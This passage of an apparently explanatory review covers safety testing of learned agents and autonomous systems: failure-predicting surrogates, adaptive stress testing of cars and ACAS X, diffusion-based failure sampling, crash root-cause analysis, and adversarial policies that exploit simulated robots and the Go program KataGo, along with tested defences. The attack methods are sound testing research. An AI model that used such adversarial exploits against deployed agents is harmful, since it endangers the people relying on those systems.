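| Humanoid | 0.066 | 0.177 | 0.198 | 12% |
| DonkeyCar | 0.128 | 0.304 | 0.422 | 39% |

DreamTest ranks failures far better than chance, but a score of 0.120 means that most of the configurations near the top of the Parking list are still safe. Its lead in Humanoid isn't statistically significant. With the old labels, its leads would have been 111%, 18% and 49%, so using them would have exaggerated the improvement without changing which method came first. All the surrogates still learned from the old labels, and training on fresh labels might improve them.

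Xu and colleagues also tested the surrogates on five sets of unfamiliar configurations, and DreamTest had the highest average on all five. Its largest lead was on Parking configurations with starting positions outside the usual range, where it scored 0.203 and the next-best surrogate scored 0.083. It also led on tracks with unusually sharp bends (0.475 against 0.329) and on Humanoid poses with an unusual torso height (0.298 against 0.231). The lead was small and not significant for the most extreme 5% of torso heights (0.327 against 0.303) and for parking slots that were never the goal in training (0.067 against 0.058). The world model therefore works better for unusual approaches to familiar slots than for slots that were never the goal in training.

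### What the imagined episodes contribute

DreamTest learns from much more data than its rivals, so its lead could come from the extra data rather than the imagined episodes. To check this, one experiment keeps the trained network but predicts failure directly from its internal summary of the configuration. Other experiments shorten the imagined episodes or use different scoring rules. The scores from these experiments use the old labels.

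| Version | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DreamTest | 0.156 | 0.210 | 0.393 |
| No imagined episode | 0.121 | 0.205 | 0.177 |
| Episodes of half the length | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.293 |
| One imagined episode only | 0.121 | 0.187 | 0.283 |
| Average failure prediction | 0.127 | 0.164 | 0.155 |
| Highest failure prediction | 0.039 | 0.191 | 0.217 |

Imagination matters most in DonkeyCar, where DreamTest without it does worse than Indago's plain classifier, which scored 0.213. In Humanoid it makes almost no difference, probably because the starting pose largely determines whether the body falls. Taking the highest failure prediction does badly in Parking, perhaps because the network learned to predict failure only from the last step of each episode, which would make its predictions for earlier steps unreliable until DreamTest weights them.

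The imagined episodes are rough copies of real ones. After 30 steps in DonkeyCar, the typical error was 0.55 in standardised units, while always predicting the average path would give 0.60. The imagined car sometimes drives on after the point where the real one crashed. These errors matter little if dangerous configurations still rank above safe ones, but they make the imagined episodes poor evidence of when or why a run goes wrong. DreamTest currently finds configurations from which the agent fails, but it does not identify the decisive steps. Xu and colleagues hope to turn the imagined episodes into readable failure reports.

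### When a search returns the failures it started with

Indago and its successors often start their searches from failures already in the training log. The search can then return a starting point unchanged or nearly unchanged, and earlier studies counted this as a new failure. In an extreme case, Xu and colleagues combined DreamTest with a genetic search in DonkeyCar. The 50 proposed configurations produced 36.8 failures on average, but 33.0 of these were exact copies of failures in the log and only 3.8 were new. Ranking 3,000 random configurations with DreamTest and running the top 50 found 12.2 new failures.

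This casts doubt on Indago's 42 failures in DonkeyCar, which also came from a genetic search that started from old failures. Biagiola and Tonella compared their results with replayed failures by sorting both into groups of similar runs and measuring each group's "purity", the share that came from its more common source. With two sources, purity cannot fall below 50%, the value for an even mixture, so finding that it was always above 50% is weak support for their conclusion that the two sets complemented each other. Purity was 54% for hill climbing in DonkeyCar when they grouped the failures by configuration, so its failures were hardly distinguishable from the replayed ones. The evidence that the searches found something different is stronger in Humanoid, where purity was above 80%.

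Xu and colleagues therefore count only *novel failures*, those whose configurations don't match any recorded failure when rounded to four decimal places. They also tried combining ten separately trained copies of each surrogate. The table shows how many of the 50 proposed configurations were novel failures, using the search that worked best for each surrogate.

| Task | DreamTest, ten copies | Best rival, ten copies | DreamTest, one copy | Best rival, one copy |
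|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | 10.2 | 5.4 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| DonkeyCar | 12.2 | 6.8 | 7.7 | 6.3 |

With ten copies, DreamTest's leads are 29%, 22% and 79%, although the Humanoid lead isn't significant. Random testing and MDPFuzz found fewer than one novel failure in Parking and DonkeyCar, and at most four in Humanoid. A budget of 50 runs is very small for MDPFuzz, which normally learns from thousands.

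A tester may not get the best results in the table, because the best search method differs between tasks and nobody knows in advance which it will be. With DreamTest, hill climbing worked best in Parking and ranking worked best in DonkeyCar. Ranking took under half an hour in DonkeyCar, while hill climbing took 30 to 40 hours because it kept producing invalid roads.

These agents also fail much more often than Uesato and colleagues' Humanoid agents. The experiments don't show whether a world model trained on a log could find failures that occur once in 100,000 episodes.

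### Counting kinds of failure

The rule for novelty is easy to satisfy. In Indago's version of Parking, a full turn changes the heading from 0 to 1, so turning the car by 0.04 degrees could make an old failure count as new. Researchers therefore also group the failed runs by what the agent did. They record the car's position or the body's height at each step, then use the standard *k-means* algorithm to sort these records into k clusters by similarity. A method *covers* a cluster if at least one of the failures it finds is in that cluster.

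Coverage doesn't show whether nearly all the failures are of one kind. Biagiola and Tonella therefore also calculate *entropy*, which measures how evenly the failures are spread. If pᵢ is the share of a method's failures in cluster i, then:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ) / log₂ k

Suppose there are two clusters of failures. If one method finds 42 failures, 41 of them in the same cluster, the entropy is 0.16. If another finds 11, split six and five, the entropy is 0.99, although both methods cover both clusters. The results in DonkeyCar were similar: Indago's genetic search found 42 failures with an entropy of 0.13, and hill climbing found 11 with an entropy of 0.87. An engineer who wants to know what can go wrong might prefer the 11 failures from hill climbing because they are spread more evenly across clusters.

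In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) introduced Indago-Nexus, which searches for configurations that are both likely to fail and different from those it has already chosen. In Parking, it found fewer failures than Indago (a median of 10 instead of 14.5), but they fell into seven clusters instead of five. In DonkeyCar, it covered 5.5 clusters instead of three, although its results varied widely between searches. In Humanoid, both tools covered only one cluster. Indago-Nexus also starts from old failures, and Bartlett and colleagues don't exclude copies of them. When Xu and colleagues excluded these copies in Parking, Indago-Nexus found 5.7 novel failures, about the same as Indago's single surrogate with a genetic search.

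The number of clusters, k, affects which failures count as different. With two clusters, all crashes might fall into one and all failures to park in time into the other, while 40 clusters might separate crashes on the left from crashes on the right. Earlier studies used a formula to choose k, but Xu and colleagues repeated the count for every k from 2 to 40. When each surrogate ranked random configurations, DreamTest covered the most clusters for almost every k in Parking and Humanoid. In DonkeyCar, several rival methods covered more when k was small, and DreamTest covered the most only when k was large. With the genetic search that mostly returned old failures, DreamTest covered 1.1 clusters per search in DonkeyCar, compared with 4.8 when it ranked random configurations.

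Comparing runs of different lengths causes another problem, which varying k doesn't remove. Xu and colleagues pad the shorter records with zeros. Suppose two Humanoid bodies fall in the same way from a height of about 1.4, one at step 70 and the other at step 120. For about 50 steps, one record contains zeros and the other contains values near 1.4, so the records look very different. Clusters in Humanoid may therefore partly reflect when the body fell rather than how. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that clusters are only a stand-in for separate faults, since one fault can make a car crash in several places and two unrelated faults can send it into the same wall.

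## Searching for the most likely crash: falsification and adaptive stress testing

Indago and DreamTest look for dangerous starting configurations and leave the rest of the episode to the agent and the simulator. A car crash may depend just as much on what happens later, such as a pedestrian speeding up or a sensor misreading a distance for half a second. Engineers who test cars and aircraft therefore often search for a sequence of *disturbances*, one for each time step, that makes the system fail.

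*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks. Falsification means finding any sequence of disturbances that makes the system violate a stated requirement. Most-likely failure analysis means finding the most probable such sequence. Failure probability estimation means estimating how often the system will fail. In each case, the tester can run the system in a simulator without knowing how it works inside.

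### Turning a requirement into a number

Suppose a car must always stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians. A plain pass or fail gives a search nothing to follow until it finds the first violation, so testers convert the requirement into a number called its *robustness*:

robustness = smallest value of (distance to the pedestrian − 2) during the run

The number is positive if the car kept the rule and negative if it broke it, and its size shows by how much.

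In an invented example, a car travels at 10 metres per second towards a pedestrian standing 27.6 metres ahead. The car brakes steadily, aiming to stop 2.6 metres short. The disturbance is a constant sensor error that makes the pedestrian seem farther away than they are.

| Second | Distance, accurate sensor | Margin | Distance, error of 0.8 m | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.6 | 25.6 | 27.6 | 25.6 |
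| 1 | 18.6 | 16.6 | 18.6 | 16.6 |
| 2 | 11.6 | 9.6 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 4.6 | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | −0.2 |

The robustness is the smallest margin, so it is 0.6 with an accurate sensor and −0.2 with the error. An optimizer might first try an error of 0.3 metres, which lowers the robustness to 0.3, and then 0.5 metres, which lowers it to 0.1. If it keeps increasing the error, it soon finds a violation of the rule. A real test may have hundreds of disturbances to adjust instead of one.

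Robustness is harder to optimize when a rule combines several quantities. Corso and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The margin at each moment is the larger of (horizontal distance − 500) and (vertical distance − 100). If the aircraft are 3,000 feet apart horizontally and 90 feet apart vertically, the margin is 2,500. A small change in altitude doesn't affect the margin, so the optimizer gets no signal to adjust altitude. Testers can rescale the quantities if they know their ranges, or optimize them one at a time.

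The survey sorts the search methods into families. Optimization methods treat the whole sequence of disturbances as a list of numbers and adjust it. Path-planning methods grow a tree of reachable states towards failure. Reinforcement learning trains an adversary to choose the disturbances step by step. Importance sampling is used mainly to estimate probabilities, as Uesato and colleagues did for their failure rates. A search that finds no failure adds some confidence, but none of these methods can prove that a complex system is safe.

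### Why falsification finds bizarre crashes

Suppose the sensor error in the example follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. An error of more than 0.6 metres, which is enough to break the rule, then occurs in about 2% of runs. But a search for the lowest robustness would continue to larger errors. An error of 2.6 metres makes the car reach the pedestrian and lowers the robustness to −2. That error is almost nine standard deviations from the average and will practically never occur.

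The problem is worse when the search controls other road users. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that such a search can almost always reach a failure, because it can make an oncoming car swerve into the lane at the last moment. A falsifier could find this crash with any driving system, so engineers would learn nothing about their own system from it.

### Rewarding probable failures

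*Adaptive stress testing* (AST), which Lee and others first published in 2015, looks for the most probable path to failure. If xᵢ is the disturbance at step i and p(xᵢ) is its probability density, the objective is:

maximise p(x₀) × p(x₁) × … × p(xₙ), provided that the run ends in failure

A learning program chooses the disturbances and receives these rewards:

- **At each step before the end:** log p(x).
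- **If the run ends in failure:** a fixed bonus.
- **If the run ends safely:** −d, where d is the distance by which the run missed a failure.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable failure gets the highest total reward. For a disturbance of x standard deviations on a bell curve, the logarithm is −x²/2 plus a constant. Suppose a crash requires errors that add up to three standard deviations over three steps. Leaving out the constants, which are the same for both sequences, three errors of one standard deviation contribute 3 × (−0.5) = −1.5 to the reward. A single error of three standard deviations, with no error in the other two steps, contributes −4.5. The first sequence is e³, or about 20, times as likely, so several ordinary errors in the same direction get a higher reward than one very large error.

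The reward for failing has to be much larger than the reward for ending safely. If a crash earned no bonus, one with a disturbance penalty of 1.5 would score −1.5, while an undisturbed run that missed by 0.6 metres would score −0.6, so the search would prefer the safe run. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) therefore subtracts 10,000 points for every safe run, plus 1,000 times the final distance between car and pedestrian. The distance term speeds up the search by favouring runs in which the two end closer together. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) presents a version that works without such hints.

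Koren and colleagues also replaced the log-probability with a substitute that doesn't always favour the more probable crash. Their penalty for each step is log(1 + M), where M is the disturbance's distance from the expected one, in standard deviations. Three errors of one standard deviation get a total penalty of 3 × log 2 = 2.08, while a single error of three standard deviations gets only log 4 = 1.39, so the search favours the single large error even though it is less probable. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes the same driving task with M itself as the penalty, which makes the two sequences equal. Using M²/2 would again favour the three smaller errors.

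### Near misses in the air

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It was due to replace an older system, TCAS. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they weren't following an instruction, and a model based on US radar data supplied the probabilities.

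The US aviation regulator provided ACAS X as a finished program, and the researchers couldn't read its internal state. They therefore had the search choose seeds for the simulator's random-number generator instead of the disturbances themselves. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the search can return to any earlier moment by replaying them.

The search method was *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible choices. It mostly follows branches that have led to high rewards but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. When it reaches a new point in the tree, it completes the run with random choices.

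The search used 2,000 runs for each of 100 two-aircraft encounters and found near collisions in 18. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none. With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting messages from one another, and ACAS X instructed them all to follow the same climb rate, so they flew closer together without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this weakness in the design and were working on it.

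Other failures were less informative. In some, a pilot steered hard against the instruction for several seconds before obeying it. In others, an aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another just as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues say that such sudden manoeuvres are even rarer than their model predicts, because pilots normally get an earlier warning of nearby traffic, and the simulator left that warning out.

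Another version of adaptive stress testing runs two systems side by side and rewards the search for finding a failure in only one. In 2,700 encounters, it found 10 where only ACAS X failed and 22 where only TCAS failed. This comparison filters out most unavoidable failures, because the other system avoided each failure it finds. It doesn't quite prove that a failure was avoidable, since the random disturbances can differ once the two systems give different instructions.

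The probabilities that Lee and colleagues report for individual failures are hard to compare because they depend on the units, as MDPFuzz's densities do. Penalties based on M don't have this problem, because an uneventful step adds no penalty.

### A car approaching a pedestrian crossing

Koren and colleagues adapted the method to a simulated car approaching a crossing at 25 miles per hour. The search controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of their position and speed. The driving program was deliberately simple and ignored anyone who hadn't yet stepped into the road.

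One study compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to choose the disturbances. A reward closer to zero means that the crash found is more probable.

| Scenario | Steps, tree search | Steps, deep learning | Reward, tree search | Reward, deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from lane centre | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
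| One pedestrian, 4 m from lane centre | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Deep learning found the more probable crash each time. Tree search did worse partly because it couldn't reduce the sensor errors to exactly zero, so many tiny errors added up. Without these errors, its rewards would have been −71, −15 and −104.

The comparison of speed is less clear. Koren and colleagues write that deep learning needed less than 1% as many simulator steps as tree search, but in the 4-metre scenario it needed 43% as many. They also multiplied the average number of steps in a single tree search by 100, to represent the effort needed for confidence in the results. Without that multiplication, tree search took an average of 18,500 steps to find a collision in the 4-metre scenario, and 4.9 million and 16.1 million in the other two. Deep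 learning then needed 43 times as many steps as tree search in the 4-metre scenario, but only a sixth and a sixteenth as many in the others. The neural network could also read the positions and speeds in the simulator, while tree search could not.

The easiest crash to find, in the 4-metre scenario, was also the most useful. The pedestrian walked almost normally, and the car hit them because it didn't react until they were in the road. An engineer could fix this by making the car look beyond the kerb. In the other two scenarios, a pedestrian turned into the car's path, and Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian. They suggest counting only collisions that are the car's fault, but this requires formal rules for assigning blame.

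The neural network also needed a new search for every starting position, even though similar positions probably lead to similar crashes. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) describe this problem in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* and present a new version that handled cases that could not be handled before.

### When the model of disturbances is wrong

An inaccurate probability model can make the search choose the wrong crash. Suppose one crash requires a pedestrian movement of two standard deviations and another requires a sensor error of three. The search chooses the pedestrian crash because the model rates it as more likely. If real pedestrians vary only half as much as the model assumes, the same movement is actually four standard deviations, and the search should have chosen the sensor crash.

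The simulated pedestrians in Koren and colleagues' study keep to their course on average, whether or not a car is coming. The researchers acknowledge that real pedestrians may notice the car and stop, so the simulation probably overestimates how likely some collisions are. Better data can improve the model, as the radar records did for aircraft, but the missing traffic warnings show that a model based on data can still omit something important.

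A simulated crash may also never happen in reality. The usual reply is that engineers can still investigate it, and Lee and colleagues passed their findings to the ACAS X developers. This is useful when there are 18 near collisions to examine and people who know how pilots behave. Simulated crashes give weaker support to a claim about how safe the system is.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer accept that the method needs accurate models of everyone involved and can get stuck on a failure that isn't the most likely. They also argue that the probability of the most likely failure limits the probability of any other. This limit holds only if the search has found the most likely failure, and it doesn't apply to the total probability of failure. Suppose the most likely crash has a probability of one in a million, and 10,000 other crashes each have a probability of one in ten million. Together, the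 others happen about once in 1,000 runs, a thousand times as often as the crash the search returns.

### Drawing from the whole range of failures

Because of this, some researchers now try to sample failures in proportion to how often they would occur. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) do this with a *diffusion model*, the kind of network behind many image generators, which turns random noise into a sample in many small steps. Their procedure works as follows:

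1. Run the system with ordinary random disturbances and record the robustness of each run.
2. Train the diffusion model to produce disturbances that lead to a requested robustness.
3. Request values between the current threshold and failure, and simulate the results.
4. Lower the threshold to match the worst of the new runs, such as the bottom half, and train again on the low-robustness runs collected so far.
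5. Repeat until the threshold reaches failure.

To check the samples, the researchers needed about 1,000 real failures for each task. In a lunar-landing game, the control program missed the landing pad only about once in 1.8 million runs, so they ran two billion random simulations, which would have taken 520 days on a single processor core.

The table shows the results for that game and for a system that pulls an F-16 fighter out of a dive. "Failure rate" is the share of generated runs that fail. "Coverage" here is the share of real failures that have a generated failure close by. The cross-entropy method repeatedly fits simple bell curves to the worst runs.

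| Task | Method | Failure rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Diffusion model | 67% | 88% |
| Lunar Lander | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| Lunar Lander | Cross-entropy | 0% | – |
| F-16 | Diffusion model | 69% | 98% |
| F-16 | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.2% |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy | 42% | 34% |

Judged by failure rate alone, adaptive stress testing was the best method for the lander, but the failures it found were nearly all alike. In the F-16 task, the researchers found no sign of separate types of failure, so the coverage of 0.2% probably means that the search kept finding almost the same crash, not that it missed other types.

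The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the method is designed to find a single path. The most likely path can also look unlike a typical failure. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but that happens only about once in 38,000 attempts, and an ordinary sequence has about ten tails. Similarly, the most likely crash contains almost no disturbance except where it is needed to cause the crash, while real crashes also contain plenty of harmless noise.

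Testers who can see inside the system can calculate how the outcome changes with each disturbance and use these gradients to guide the sampling. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer do this in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023). In one of their tests, the black-box methods found only failures caused by sensor noise, while their method also found failures with other causes.

In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) extended the diffusion approach to any starting position at a simulated junction. They trained a separate model for each road another car might arrive from. When that car came from the same road as the car under test, random sensor noise caused a crash about once in 690,000 runs. With noise from the diffusion model, 21% of runs ended in a crash, and the samples covered 80% of the real failures.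 The cross-entropy method found no crashes.

The benefit was much smaller where crashes were already common. When the other car came from the opposite road, random noise caused one crash in about 1,300 runs. After 90 hours of training, the diffusion model caused one in about 210 runs, while the cross-entropy method caused one in 77. The diffusion model still covered 90% of the real failures, compared with 48% for the cross-entropy method, but it covered only 43% when the other car came from the west.

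Samplers can also miss rare types of failure. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports an attempt to train one model for all four roads. Crashes with oncoming cars were so common that they dominated the training data, and the model undersampled other types. The researchers went back to four separate models, which requires knowing in advance how to divide the situations.

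Adaptive stress testing is still used alongside these samplers. For example, *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, treats falsification, failure probability, formal proofs and runtime monitoring as parts of one subject.

### From a crash to its cause

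All these searches return sequences of disturbances, which may be hundreds of numbers long. *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, a Stanford thesis, presents a way to search for short logical descriptions of disturbances that cause failure, such as "the pedestrian speeds up at some point in the first two seconds." These descriptions cover only events around the car, not the fault inside it.

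Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ROCAS*, look for both. Their program tries to identify the object that triggered a crash and the setting in the driving software that made the car respond badly. One group of crashes involved Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, which mistook a slowly moving car for a stationary one and hit it. The analysis went as follows:

1. **Replay the crash** in a simulator.
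2. **Change the surroundings** as little as possible until the crash disappears. Raising the other car's speed from 0.98 to 1.2 metres per second was enough, so that car was the trigger.
3. **Compare the two runs.** The parts of the software constantly send each other messages. ROCAS looks for the part whose messages begin to differ sharply first in the moments before the crash. Here it was the part that predicts how other vehicles will move.
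4. **Change the software's settings**, with the original surroundings restored. Apollo treated anything slower than 0.99 metres per second as stationary. Lowering that limit to 0.50 prevented the crash.

The car must also drive almost exactly as it originally did until shortly before the crash, because otherwise the program could prevent every crash by keeping the car parked.

Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents, which they grouped into 12 types. The accidents came from earlier studies that had confirmed their causes, so the team could check ROCAS's answers. ROCAS found the responsible setting for 10 of the 12 types. Comparing the messages reduced the number of settings to search by 85.8% on average. A search through all 1,114 of Apollo's settings found nothing in 12 hours.

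The two unsuccessful types had no wrong setting to find. In one, other vehicles hit the stationary car from the side or behind, and the software could not avoid them. In the other, no route to the destination was possible, and the car wandered off the road.

Changing a setting can prevent a crash even if the setting didn't cause it. LAV, a research driving system, stopped suddenly because it responded to the wrong traffic light. Its software brakes when the estimated need to brake exceeds 0.10, and ROCAS prevented the stop by raising that limit to 0.90. But the underlying mistake was that the system misread the scene, and a car with the new limit might run a red light. Feng and colleagues tested the changed settings on 200 slightly altered versions of the original runs, and the cars completed their trips more often than before. Because those scenes closely resemble the ones that led to the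 changes, this result is weak evidence that the changes are safe elsewhere. The researchers say that an engineer still has to examine how the software uses the setting.

ROCAS also depends on software with separate parts and named settings. If a single trained network turns camera images directly into steering and braking, ROCAS can still identify the object that triggered the crash, but it can't locate the fault in the network.

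## Opponents trained to make a policy fail, from games to traffic

The driving version of adaptive stress testing needed a new search for every starting position, because the disturbances it found fitted only one situation. A tester can instead train an opponent that shares the agent's environment, watches the agent and reacts to make it fail. Researchers call this opponent an *adversarial policy* and the agent, which stays fixed, the *victim*.

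Earlier attacks on trained agents usually altered what the agent observed, for example by adding noise to a camera image. Gimitest (Gross and colleagues) still uses "adversarial testing" in this sense, with the example of a spaceship that receives a false altitude reading. Another driver can't rewrite a car's camera image, but can change what the camera sees by moving. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such movement alone can make an agent fail.

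### Winning by lying down

The victim's policy doesn't change during the attack, so the adversary can treat it as part of the environment. This reduces the two-player game to a one-player task, to which any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can be applied. Gleave and colleagues rewarded the adversary for a win and penalized it for a loss or a draw. It could play against the victim as often as it liked but had no access to the victim's network weights.

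The victims were simulated robots from an earlier project, trained by *self-play* against older versions of their opponents. They trained for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps, and each adversary trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many. In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker never stands up. It falls to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. This blocker wins 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal one.

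Gleave and colleagues also tested blockers that moved at random or not at all, to check whether any unusual opponent would confuse the runner. These blockers won less than 1% of games. In a penalty shootout, goalkeepers that behaved in the same two ways won 30% to 50% of the time, so the adversary's success in that game is weaker evidence that it exploited a specific flaw.

In the most informative test, the researchers hid the opponent by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position and leaving everything else unchanged.

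| Runner | Wins for normal blocker | Wins for adversarial blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Blocker hidden | 78% | 1% |

Hiding a normal blocker from the runner harms its performance, but hiding the adversary makes it almost unbeatable. Since the same network can win, its failures were avoidable, and they come from its response to the adversary's posture. Few of the other searches identify the responsible input this clearly, though the test doesn't show at which step the runner goes wrong.

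The attack was less successful in sumo wrestling, where an adversary that falls over loses immediately. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but it won only 62% and 45% of games against the other two victims, less often than normal opponents did. It did much worse still when both wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are safer when the adversary controls fewer of the numbers they observe (15 for the four-legged body and 24 for the humanoid). But the bodies differ in other ways too, and the four-legged one may simply be harder to topple.

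Training the runner further against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate in You Shall Not Pass from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first had. The new adversary also lay on the ground, but it won by physically tripping the runner, a weakness that the extra training had not removed.

### Steering a Go program into a ring

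The simulated robots played below human level, so their weaknesses might only have reflected poor training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked a much stronger victim. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. Connected stones of one colour form a group. A player captures an opponent's group by filling the last of its *liberties*, the empty points next to it.

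KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, combines a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning with a search that looks ahead from the current position. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits, KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

Their adversary also looks ahead, but it predicts KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's own network. It started by playing randomly and trained against early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger versions, then versions that searched more. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

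The first successful attack exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. The adversary left a few stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo, playing without search, passed too early. Under the computer rules that KataGo used, the territory around those stones then didn't count as KataGo's. The adversary won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Human players would normally agree that such stones are dead and remove them, so whether this counts as a failure depends on the oracle. A simple rule against passing early stopped the attack completely.

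Wang and colleagues then repeated the attack on KataGo with this rule in place. The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, surrounded the ring and captured it. The same strategy also worked against KataGo without the rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
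| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but ten million visits take more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer. The last figure is uncertain by about 12 percentage points in either direction because it comes from only 50 games.

The adversary loses to amateurs, so KataGo's losses to it were avoidable. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a KataGo program on a public Go server. The researcher won even after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. The rings are therefore a failure region that a person can describe and reach on purpose.

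KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the estimate stays high for many moves after the loss has become irreversible. The decisive mistake, the point of no return and the drop in the network's estimate can therefore be far apart. This is a problem for testing methods that rely on the agent's own predictions. STARLA, for example, groups states by predicted reward, so it could put a position where the ring can no longer be saved in the same group as one that KataGo is winning.

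### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

Rings are rare when KataGo plays against itself, so the network has few chances to learn about them. A contributor to the online discussion *Go has been un-solved* suggests that the network learned a shortcut in which neighbouring stones pass along counts of their liberties. This would work in more than 99.9% of cases, but on a ring a count could travel all the way round and include the same liberties twice. KataGo's network was *convolutional*, meaning that it processes the board by combining information from small patches, which might favour such local shortcuts.

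*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already been using the first since December 2022, starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from hand-written positions with rings. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds, each time training KataGo against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the third, they replaced the convolutional network with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

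The table shows how newly trained or retrained adversaries did against each defence.

| Defence | Attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
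| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows don't rank the defences, because the number of visits differs between them and greatly affects the win rates. The separately trained adversary in the fifth row won only 4% of games when KataGo had 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the win rate of the ring attack in the first row fell from 65% to 27% at 65,536 visits.

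Both kinds of extra training worked against the attacks used in that training. The original adversary never beat the network trained on hand-written positions, and the network from the nine rounds beat all the earlier adversaries in the series. But each defended network still lost to new kinds of ring. A human player would see little difference between the rings and wouldn't find the new ones much harder to handle. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains that rings vary in many ways at once, including their size, the number of liberties and whether the stones inside are safe. The network doesn't generalise well between these combinations, and each adversary's search ends after finding one or two weaknesses.

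The vision transformer's defeat shows that convolution can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never have to learn about positions that both sides avoid. An adversary can lead the game into those positions. In one game on the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*, the adversary gets KataGo to form pairs of stones two spaces apart, normally an efficient shape. The first pair appears at move 24, and by move 102 KataGo has a large ring.

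The "gift" attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo gives away two stones and needs to capture one back. But the recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid, so the adversary rescues a group that had seemed dead. KataGo's developer found that the network's predictions in these positions didn't change when the repetition rule changed, although that rule is one of the network's inputs. The same shape is usually harmless, so the network probably learned to ignore the rule there. The mistake becomes visible within two or three moves, so more search corrects it more easily than the mistake with the ring.

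Testing a repair only on known failures is not enough. The network from the nine rounds would score very well on such a test, yet a new adversary beat it after less than 5% as much training. ProbeAgent's sibling tasks would be a better check, but only if they varied the features that matter to the network, which may differ from those that matter to a person. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them, so a faster search for failures could make this kind of training more practical.

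### Newer evidence from board games

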